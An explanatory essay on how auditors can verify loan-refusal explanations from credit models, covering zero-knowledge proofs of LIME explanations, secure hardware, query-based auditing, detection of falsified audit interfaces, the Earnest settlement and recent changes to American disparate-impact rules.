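The team also measured how often LIME's formula agreed with the model on cases near the applicant. Simplifying LIME to reduce the computation needed for proofs did little to lower this agreement, and the differences between the standard versions were mostly within the margin of error. BorderLIME agreed with the model at least as often as standard LIME, and sometimes more often. Rounding the networks' weights to four decimal places, which the proof software required, reduced their accuracy by about 1 percentage point.

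### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the committed model made this decision from this data, and that LIME, with the public settings, gave this explanation. The bank can still replace its model, but it must publish a new commitment, which everyone can see.

The proof does not show that the model is fair. If the committed model penalises women, the bank can still prove that each refusal came from that model. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) presents a separate proof of fairness for neural networks. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) makes such proofs more efficient by using the model's weights and summary information about the applicants instead of a specific dataset.

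A proof also doesn't make LIME informative. If the model refuses our applicant by a wide margin, it may also refuse all 300 altered versions of her. LIME then has no differences to explain, and the bank can prove that it followed the fixed method even though its letter gives her no useful information. BorderLIME is designed to avoid this problem.

The data may also be wrong, and the proof would still be valid. To check the proof, the applicant has to know which data the bank used, so she could notice if her records contained a stranger's debt.

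The most serious gap is that ExpProof assumes the bank trained its model honestly. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could train a model to make biased decisions and still produce innocent-looking explanations. ExpProof would stop a bank from using one model for real people and another for LIME's artificial cases, as Slack and colleagues did in their experiments. But if a single network had learned to treat the two kinds of case differently, the bank could commit to that network and prove everything the network did.

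A proof of training could narrow this gap by showing that the committed model came from a declared training program and dataset. Sharma (2026) measured proving time, verification time and proof size for simple credit models on the Taiwanese data in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*. At the largest setting, with 256 customers per step and 23 features, each training step took about 3 seconds to prove and half a second to verify, and added 80 kilobytes to the proof. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take the bank about 50 minutes to prove and the auditor about 8 minutes to verify. The system assumes, but does not yet enforce, that two separate commitments to the training data contain the same data.

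If a regulator drew the random seed, a proof of training could also show that the bank had used that seed. The regulator would still have to inspect the program for hidden objectives and ask how the bank chose its training data.

### Trusted inspectors and secure hardware

A regulator could avoid most of this mathematics by sending an inspector to read the model and rerun LIME. Another option is secure hardware, a protected part of a computer chip that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The chip computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An auditor can then confirm remotely that the agreed program produced the explanation.

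| | Who outside the bank sees the model | What the applicant has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The inspector | The inspector's honesty and skill | Staff time |
| Secure hardware | Nobody | The chip's manufacturer and design | Special equipment |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody | The cryptography and its software | Minutes of computing per letter |

Of these, only inspection can uncover problems nobody thought to specify in advance. An inspector who finds an odd variable in the model can ask an employee why it is there. But she needs to know that the model she is reading is the one the bank uses, so commitments are valuable here too.

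Secure hardware is already common. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones use it to protect fingerprints and cloud companies rent it out, and describes it as a cheaper alternative to zero-knowledge proofs. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used it to audit a language model with 8 billion parameters. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) cost $5.80 on the secure hardware, $2.61 on similar processors without protection, and $0.12 on a graphics chip. They expect newer chips to reduce the extra cost considerably. The extra cost would hardly matter for a credit model with a few thousand parameters.

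Secure hardware requires everyone to trust its manufacturer, and Schnabl and colleagues cite several attacks that researchers have found on such chips. The evidence also depends on an up-to-date record of what the approved program should look like, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out in a design for public funding decisions.

Zero-knowledge proofs also require trust. Scaramuzza and colleagues say the proofs shift it from the bank's honesty to the cryptography and the link between the proof and the model. The kind of commitment ExpProof uses would fail against a sufficiently powerful quantum computer.

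They also warn that when an auditor checks a bank only on a set of test cases, the bank can prove that an approved model scored those cases correctly while using another model for its customers. Volkswagen's cars similarly behaved differently during emissions tests. Secure hardware can rule this out by identifying the program that is running. ExpProof rules it out for any applicant who receives and checks a proof of her own decision.

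A cheaper arrangement would be to prove only a sample of letters. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a system by Guo and colleagues that records every decision in a tamper-evident chain and proves a random few. Suppose a bank falsifies 5 per cent of its letters. If the auditor picks 60 at random after the bank has sent them all, her chance of picking at least one false letter is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

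The bank could not produce a valid proof for that letter. The 60 proofs would take an hour and a half, at 1.5 minutes each. Sampling would give little help to a single applicant, though, because the auditor would probably not pick her letter.

### Other explanations and larger models

ExpProof covers only LIME, and there appears to be no equivalent for SHAP yet. *Verified SHAP* (2026) calculates guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a neural network's SHAP values, which would help an inspector who has the model but not an applicant who doesn't. *ZK-Value* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs for Shapley values, the game-theory idea behind SHAP, but it measures how much each piece of training data was worth. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel's *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) also deals with training data.

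Counterfactuals should be much easier to prove than LIME's explanations. To prove that our applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, the bank needs to prove just one decision besides her own. Scaramuzza and colleagues proved a single decision by a small neural network for German Credit in 0.74 seconds. The applicant would learn the answer to one query without getting query access. The proof would not show that £45,000 was the smallest sufficient income, or rule out a more damaging counterfactual that the bank could have offered. The closest recent work, *Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations for Federated AI* (Berning, Dunning and colleagues, 2026), is about keeping data private while generating counterfactuals.

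Proofs for large language models still take too much computation to be practical. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cites an earlier system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one output of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving the 300 outputs for one LIME explanation would take 75 hours. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) extended such proofs to DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, but found them computationally intensive.

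Companies have barely begun to use these proofs for AI. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered proofs of their models' outputs as a product, and attributes this to the computation such proofs require for the most advanced models. In finance, *Post Quantum Credit Scoring* (2026), a study on the website of the financial group SCBX, includes zero-knowledge proofs in a credit-scoring design, but their purpose is to protect customers' data. Many credit models are small enough to avoid the computation problem, so lenders probably have the means to prove their explanations but lack a reason to do so.

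## What do explanations add once outcomes can be tested directly?

An auditor may not need a bank's explanations even if the bank can prove that it followed the agreed method. Bordt and colleagues raise this objection near the end of their critique. It is the hardest to answer because it applies even if every explanation is true.

### The argument for ignoring the bank's reasons

The argument's premise is that an auditor can check a bank's letters only if she can query its model. She also has to know which features the model uses, but she doesn't need its code or training data. Bordt and colleagues accept that she could use this access to check the explanations, for example by testing whether a small change in an application produces a very different explanation. But she could also use it to look for discrimination directly, which requires no explanations.

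Suppose the auditor submits applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, taken from her own dataset, to the bank's model. It approves 60 per cent of the men and 45 per cent of the women, a parity gap of 15 percentage points with a margin of error of about 4 points. She could not learn this from a letter to a single applicant. She can then resubmit the women's applications with only their sex changed and count how many decisions change. She chooses both tests herself, so the results don't depend on which explanations the bank chooses to give.

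If the bank also gave the auditor its code and training data, she could retrain the model with other settings and generate her own explanations. Bordt and colleagues don't object to this, even though her tests might closely resemble the bank's explanation methods, because she designs and runs them herself. They conclude that once she can query the model, the bank's explanations "are useless".

They also say that query access may not reveal everything that matters legally, and that researchers have yet to work out how much it can. So explanations could still be worth having if they helped an auditor find something she would otherwise miss or find only slowly.

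### Can explanations save queries?

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calculates how many queries explanations can save an auditor who wants to know whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature, such as sex. The model is sensitive to sex if at least one pair of applications that differ only in sex gets different decisions.

Without explanations, an auditor can test random pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. If changing the sex changes the decision in 1 per cent of pairs, she needs to test 459 pairs for a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one where it does. This method works for any kind of model, but it takes a long time if the feature being tested rarely affects the decision.

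A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. For such a model, a single counterfactual is enough to show whether the model uses a feature, provided it is the nearest case with the opposite decision. Suppose a bank's formula is 3 × income − 4 × debt, in suitable units, and an applicant is 25 points short. The shortest route to approval raises her income by 3 and cuts her debt by 4, because 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25. These changes are in proportion to the weights. If the formula also gave a weight of 1 to a rating of her postcode, the shortest route would change all three features, by about 2.9, 3.8 and 1.0. The auditor only has to check whether the postcode rating changes, because it stays the same only if its weight is zero.

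The bank's usual letter, "You would have got the loan with £45,000", changes only income, so the auditor can't use it to learn the weight of any other feature. A short counterfactual is easier for an applicant to act on, but this auditor needs one that changes every feature the model uses.

For decision trees, the explanation lists the conditions on the applicant's path through the tree. If one of them involves sex, the auditor knows that the tree uses it. If not, she submits another application with one of the values on the path changed, so that it goes down a different branch. At worst, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the tree. Yadav and colleagues ran the method 1,000 times on each of several trees and found that it usually needed far fewer queries than that. The table shows their results for the two datasets where the auditor was checking whether the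 tree used sex.

| Data and depth of tree | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes, 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Census incomes, 12 | 552 | 9 | 299 |
| Census incomes, 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit card default, 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit card default, 12 | 629 | 36 | 276 |
| Credit card default, 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

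All these trees used sex, so the figures are the number of queries needed to catch a model that uses it. To clear a model that doesn't, the auditor would have to explore every branch, which could take hundreds of queries.

Anchors, which describe a region where nearly everyone gets the same decision, helped less reliably. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who earns less than £40,000, and an applicant who earns £30,000 learns that the bank refuses everyone who earns between £20,000 and £30,000. This is true, but an auditor who knows that a higher income helps could have worked it out from the refusal alone. Yadav and colleagues prove that anchors like this do not reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. More typical anchors did reduce it, and on the census data the auditor needed less than half as many queries to estimate a linear model's weights at least as accurately as without them.

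### If the explanations may be false

All these savings depend on the provider answering truthfully, an assumption the 2022 critics would reject. Yadav and colleagues concede that the auditor cannot detect a provider that answers every query with a model other than the one it really uses. They suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's queries.

If the decisions are genuine but the explanations may be false, checking the explanations can take more test cases than they save. Suppose a provider states what share of people in an anchor's region get the same decision. To check that share to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, the auditor may need about 740 cases. If changing the applicant's sex changes the decision in 5 per cent of pairs, random testing would find such a pair with the same confidence after 59 pairs. Yadav and colleagues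 therefore recommend direct testing over verified anchors when the provider is likely to lie, as Bordt and colleagues would.

Counterfactuals are easier to check, but only in part. One query can confirm that the altered applicant would get the loan, but not that she is the *nearest* such case, which the shortcut for linear models requires. In the postcode-rating example, the bank could send the applicant a counterfactual that changes only income and debt. Those changes would get her the loan, but they put the counterfactual at a distance of 5, while the nearest approved case is 4.9 away. An auditor who assumed the bank's counterfactual was the nearest would wrongly conclude that the model ignores postcodes. Yadav and colleagues suggest sampling at random for a closer case, but here only about one in 3,600 points within a distance of 5 would get the loan.

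The auditor has a much quicker test, because the bank's counterfactual has given her an applicant who only just gets the loan. If lowering that applicant's postcode rating slightly leads to a refusal, the rating matters. She can confirm with queries that the case is borderline, so she doesn't have to trust the bank. Borderline cases are useful because a small penalty is enough to change the decision. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a two-point penalty for women would change the decision for only 2 per cent of randomly chosen applicants, but it would show up at once when tested on someone who had only just passed.

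But the auditor could also find a borderline case without the bank's help. If the model refuses an applicant with £30,000 and accepts the same applicant with £60,000, the auditor can try £45,000 and keep halving the interval. Eight queries bring her to within about £120 of the threshold. The counterfactual saves these eight queries, which matters if the bank charges for them or might notice the audit, but that is a weak reason to rely on explanations.

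Explanations should help more when the provider thinks it has nothing to hide. A bank that does not know its model discriminates has no reason to falsify the decision-tree path it gives as an explanation. That path could point the auditor to a feature she would not have thought to test.

### Falsified outcomes

The case for ignoring explanations also depends on the auditor being able to trust the decisions she sees. A provider that would lie in a letter explaining a decision might also mislead her about the decisions themselves.

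Regulators often query a system through an interface that the provider builds for them. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) considers a provider that connects this interface to a fairer model than the one it uses for customers. The revised version cites a real discrepancy from 2024, when researchers found that TikTok's research and public interfaces did not match during the European elections. The discrepancy may not have been deliberate, but nobody could have noticed it from one interface alone.

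They measure fairness by the disparate impact ratio, the lower of two groups' approval rates divided by the higher. The bank that approves 45 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men has a ratio of 0.75, below the usual American benchmark of 0.8, which comes from hiring guidelines.

In their simulation on census data, the real model had a ratio of 0.24. The provider could reach 0.8 by reporting about a third of women's unfavourable decisions as favourable. An auditor who used only the official interface would have passed the model. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues argue that more queries would not help her, because she would just measure the false model more precisely.

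Their remedy is to compare some of the answers with a second source that the provider has not manipulated, such as the public interface. The two sources may contain different information. For example, a recruitment system's official interface might record each candidate's gender, while the public one accepts only a CV. The auditor can then guess gender from the first name. A simple rule based on name endings was right for 94.2 per cent of the French names in the simulation.

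Some of these guesses are wrong, so an honest provider will also produce mismatches. In 127 cross-checks, the auditor should expect about seven mismatches from wrong guesses alone, so she would need to see roughly a dozen before suspecting manipulation. When she used 127 of her 750 queries as cross-checks, she detected the manipulation 70 per cent of the time. Using about 340 raised this to 100 per cent but made her estimate of the ratio less precise.

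The auditor must measure for herself how often the guesses are wrong. If she accepted a provider's claim that they were wrong 15 per cent of the time, she would expect 19 mismatches, and finding 12 would not make her suspicious. The approach also fails if the provider can recognise her on the public interface and give her false answers there too.

### Hiding in ordinary errors

An auditor without a second source could use her own knowledge of the right answers. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), the auditor has a dataset with known outcomes. She submits the cases to the provider and flags it if its answers contain more errors than a competent model should make.

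The auditor must keep her dataset secret, because a provider that knows what she will accept as plausible can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. Even when the dataset was secret, a provider could hide a parity gap of 10 to 20 points in tests on employment records and photographs of celebrities. As the auditor increased her sample towards 5,000 cases, the hidden gap shrank to nothing in only one of the four settings shown, which involved recognising whether a person was smiling.

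Falsified answers stand out in smile prediction because the task is fairly easy. On harder tasks, a model makes many mistakes even when its answers aren't falsified, so false answers can pass for ordinary errors. Credit decisions are probably among the harder tasks. The decision trees in the XAudit experiments predicted credit card default correctly only about 81 per cent of the time, and hiding a 10-point gap between groups of equal size requires changing just 5 per cent of the answers.

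The study assumes the provider sees all the auditor's queries at once and knows they come from her, which makes her task difficult. She would do better if she could mix her queries with customers' applications.

Sometimes an auditor receives a sample of the provider's records instead of querying the system. Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, tested how much unfairness a provider could hide by altering such a sample. In their scenario, a supervisor with the full dataset uses seven statistical tests to check whether the sample is representative.

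On the census income data, the true ratio was 0.30. With a sample of a tenth of the full dataset, the provider could raise the ratio to 0.54 without failing any of the tests. With a sample twice as large, it could reach only 0.42. Data on bank account fraud were much easier to manipulate: the provider could raise a ratio of 0.35 to a perfect 1 with the smaller sample and to 0.80 with the larger one. This was partly because only about 1 per cent of the records involved fraud, so a few changes made a big difference.

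In three of the seven datasets, the provider could reach the 0.8 benchmark undetected even with the larger sample. In two of those three, the true ratio was already 0.67 or higher. Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors use large samples and several different tests, and that they not let the provider choose the sample. The supervisor in their experiment could have calculated the ratio from the full dataset, so the experiment matters most where a supervisor checks the sample but leaves the fairness calculation to someone else.

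### Letters as a second source

A bank has no public interface where anyone can watch it make loans, but an auditor can compare its audit interface with the decision letters its customers hold. The bank wrote those letters before the audit and cannot take them back. If Alice has a letter refusing her a loan, and the audit interface approves an applicant with exactly her data, the auditor has found a mismatch.

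The refusal alone would be enough to expose this mismatch. The explanation helps when the auditor's case differs from Alice's. If the letter states a firm rule, such as a minimum income, it contradicts every false approval that breaks the rule, whereas a refusal without a reason contradicts only the approval of an identical case. A bank that planned to falsify its audit could protect itself by writing vaguer letters.

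### When the reasons and the rates conflict

Even accurate approval rates leave a good deal open. The auditor with 1,000 men and 1,000 women found a gap of 15 points, but she does not know what caused it. Suppose the bank says that the women earn less, and nearly all its letters to refused women give low income as the main reason. She can test this by comparing men and women with similar incomes:

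| Income | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|
| Under £25,000 | 40 of 200 (20%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| £25,000 to £40,000 | 240 of 400 (60%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |
| Over £40,000 | 320 of 400 (80%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |
| All | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |

If the bank had approved women in each income band at the same rate as men, it would have approved 60 + 240 + 240 = 540 of them. Income therefore accounts for 6 points of the gap and leaves 9 unexplained. The individual letters may still be true, because a higher income might have got each of these women the loan. But the bank's general claim is false, unless the bands are too wide and the women in each one earn less than the men.

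The auditor should rule that out first by comparing people whose incomes are almost the same. If the 9 points remain, she next resubmits the applications of the 220 refused women in the middle band with only their sex changed. If many decisions change, the model is using sex directly. Suppose none of the decisions change.

The men and women in this band must then differ in some other way. The auditor compares their records and finds that many of the women, but hardly any of the men, have taken a career break. When she removes the breaks from the 220 applications, the model approves 60 of them. Those 60 loans would raise the women's approval rate in this band from 45 per cent to 60, the same as the men's.

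For each of these 60 women, the career break alone made the difference between a loan and a refusal, but the letters mentioned only income. The bank might reply that a raise would also have been enough. She can check that defence by recalculating which factors lost each woman the most points. If the career break was one of the main ones, the bank should have disclosed it under the American rules for explaining scored refusals.

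Finally, she needs to know whether career breaks predict who will fail to repay. She can't learn this from the approval rates or the letters, so she would need records of past loans. She could also ask the bank to retrain its model without career breaks and measure how much accuracy it loses. If the model loses almost none, the bank will find it hard to justify using career breaks.

Bordt and colleagues could fairly point out that the auditor found the cause through her own tests. She could have skipped the letters and changed each of the model's 12 features in turn for all 220 applicants, which would have taken only 2,640 queries. The letters gave her a claim to test first, which saved some time. More importantly, she needed them to discover that the bank had kept 60 women from learning why it refused them. That would be wrong even if the bank had a good reason to count career breaks.

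The approval rates also don't show which of the 220 women are among the 60, so each woman needs a counterfactual about her own application to find out. A woman whose application would have failed even without the career break has a weak complaint about it, although she belongs to a group that the bank treated worse.

Outcomes can also look fair when an explanation suggests discrimination. Suppose a bank approves 50 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women, but tells one woman in a letter that her maternity leave counted against her. The rates might be equal because women do better on another factor, such as missed payments. An auditor who looked only at the rates would have no reason to investigate. The letter gives her one, and she can resubmit other mothers' applications without the leave to see how many the model refused because of it.

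### A lender accused on both counts

A Massachusetts settlement combined the two kinds of evidence. In July 2025, the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle state allegations that its lending practices harmed Black and Hispanic applicants and that it sent applicants inaccurate reasons for refusals (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

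*Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's settlement agreement with Earnest, describes a model for refinancing student loans that used the average default rate at the applicant's college until September 2017. According to the state, this variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points, which affected approvals and loan terms. The allegation does not include the size of the disparity. The state also said that Earnest had never tested its models for such effects.

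A refusal letter might not have mentioned the college variable, even if that was the real reason for the refusal. When employees refused an application by hand, they chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times, the menu left out some of the educational variables that the models used, including the college default rate, the school's rank and the type of degree. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another one.

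Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. According to the state, this model sometimes failed to produce a specific reason, and an employee who could not see why the lending model had refused the applicant then had to work out the reason.

This case gives critics of explanations some support, because someone who relied on the letters could have missed the college variable, which they could have found by examining the model's inputs and testing their effects by race. The case also shows that letters can be false without anyone planning to deceive. An outdated menu of reasons would have misled applicants as much as a deliberate lie. An auditor who finds a false reason should therefore ask how the bank produced it before treating it as evidence of bad faith.

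On the other hand, the letters gave the state an additional charge. The state could compare the menu of reasons with the list of variables in the models and argue that some applicants must have received the wrong reasons. It did not need to show that the model harmed one racial group more than another to make this argument.

Under the settlement, Earnest must stop using the college default rate and must test its lending models for discrimination every year. It must also keep an inventory of its models, with their training data, parameters and dates of use. For each application, it must record the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used that prediction and the final decision. These records would let an auditor check an old letter against the model in use at the time and compare the reasons in the letters with the approval rates from the same period.

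### Disparate impact in American lending law

The Earnest case relied partly on disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm. The federal government has since rejected this theory under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had referred to an "effects test" since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an article by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the test's removal. In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB issued a rule (*12 CFR Part 1002*) that removed the effects test and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability.

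The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, but the agency had already changed its practice. In the spring, it told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact to supervise lenders or enforce the law and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to the law firm Venable's summary, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

It is unclear whether the courts will accept the agency's interpretation, according to another law firm's guide, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development organisations sued to overturn the changes, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which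 is helping to represent the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second lawsuit against the rule.

States can also apply their own laws. Massachusetts brought its claims against Earnest under a state law on unfair and deceptive practices, although it based many of them on the federal Act. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that the rule pushes lenders to take race into account (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender may therefore face different standards in different states until the courts decide these cases.

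The federal change makes explanations more important to an auditor in one respect. The CFPB's (2026) summary of the rule lists changes to disparate impact, the ban on discouraging applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but not to the duty to give refused applicants accurate reasons. A federal examiner who found a menu like Earnest's today could still object to the inaccurate letters, even though her agency would no longer act on the racial disparity alone.

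She would find it harder to use the letters to prove intentional discrimination. Suppose she investigated the bank that penalised career breaks and told 60 women that their income was the problem. The false reasons might make her suspect that the bank knew it was discriminating and wanted to hide it. But this would be indirect evidence, and the agency says it is looking for direct evidence. An email in which a manager proposed the penalty to avoid lending to mothers would be direct evidence. She is unlikely to find anything so explicit in a refusal letter or a table of approval rates.
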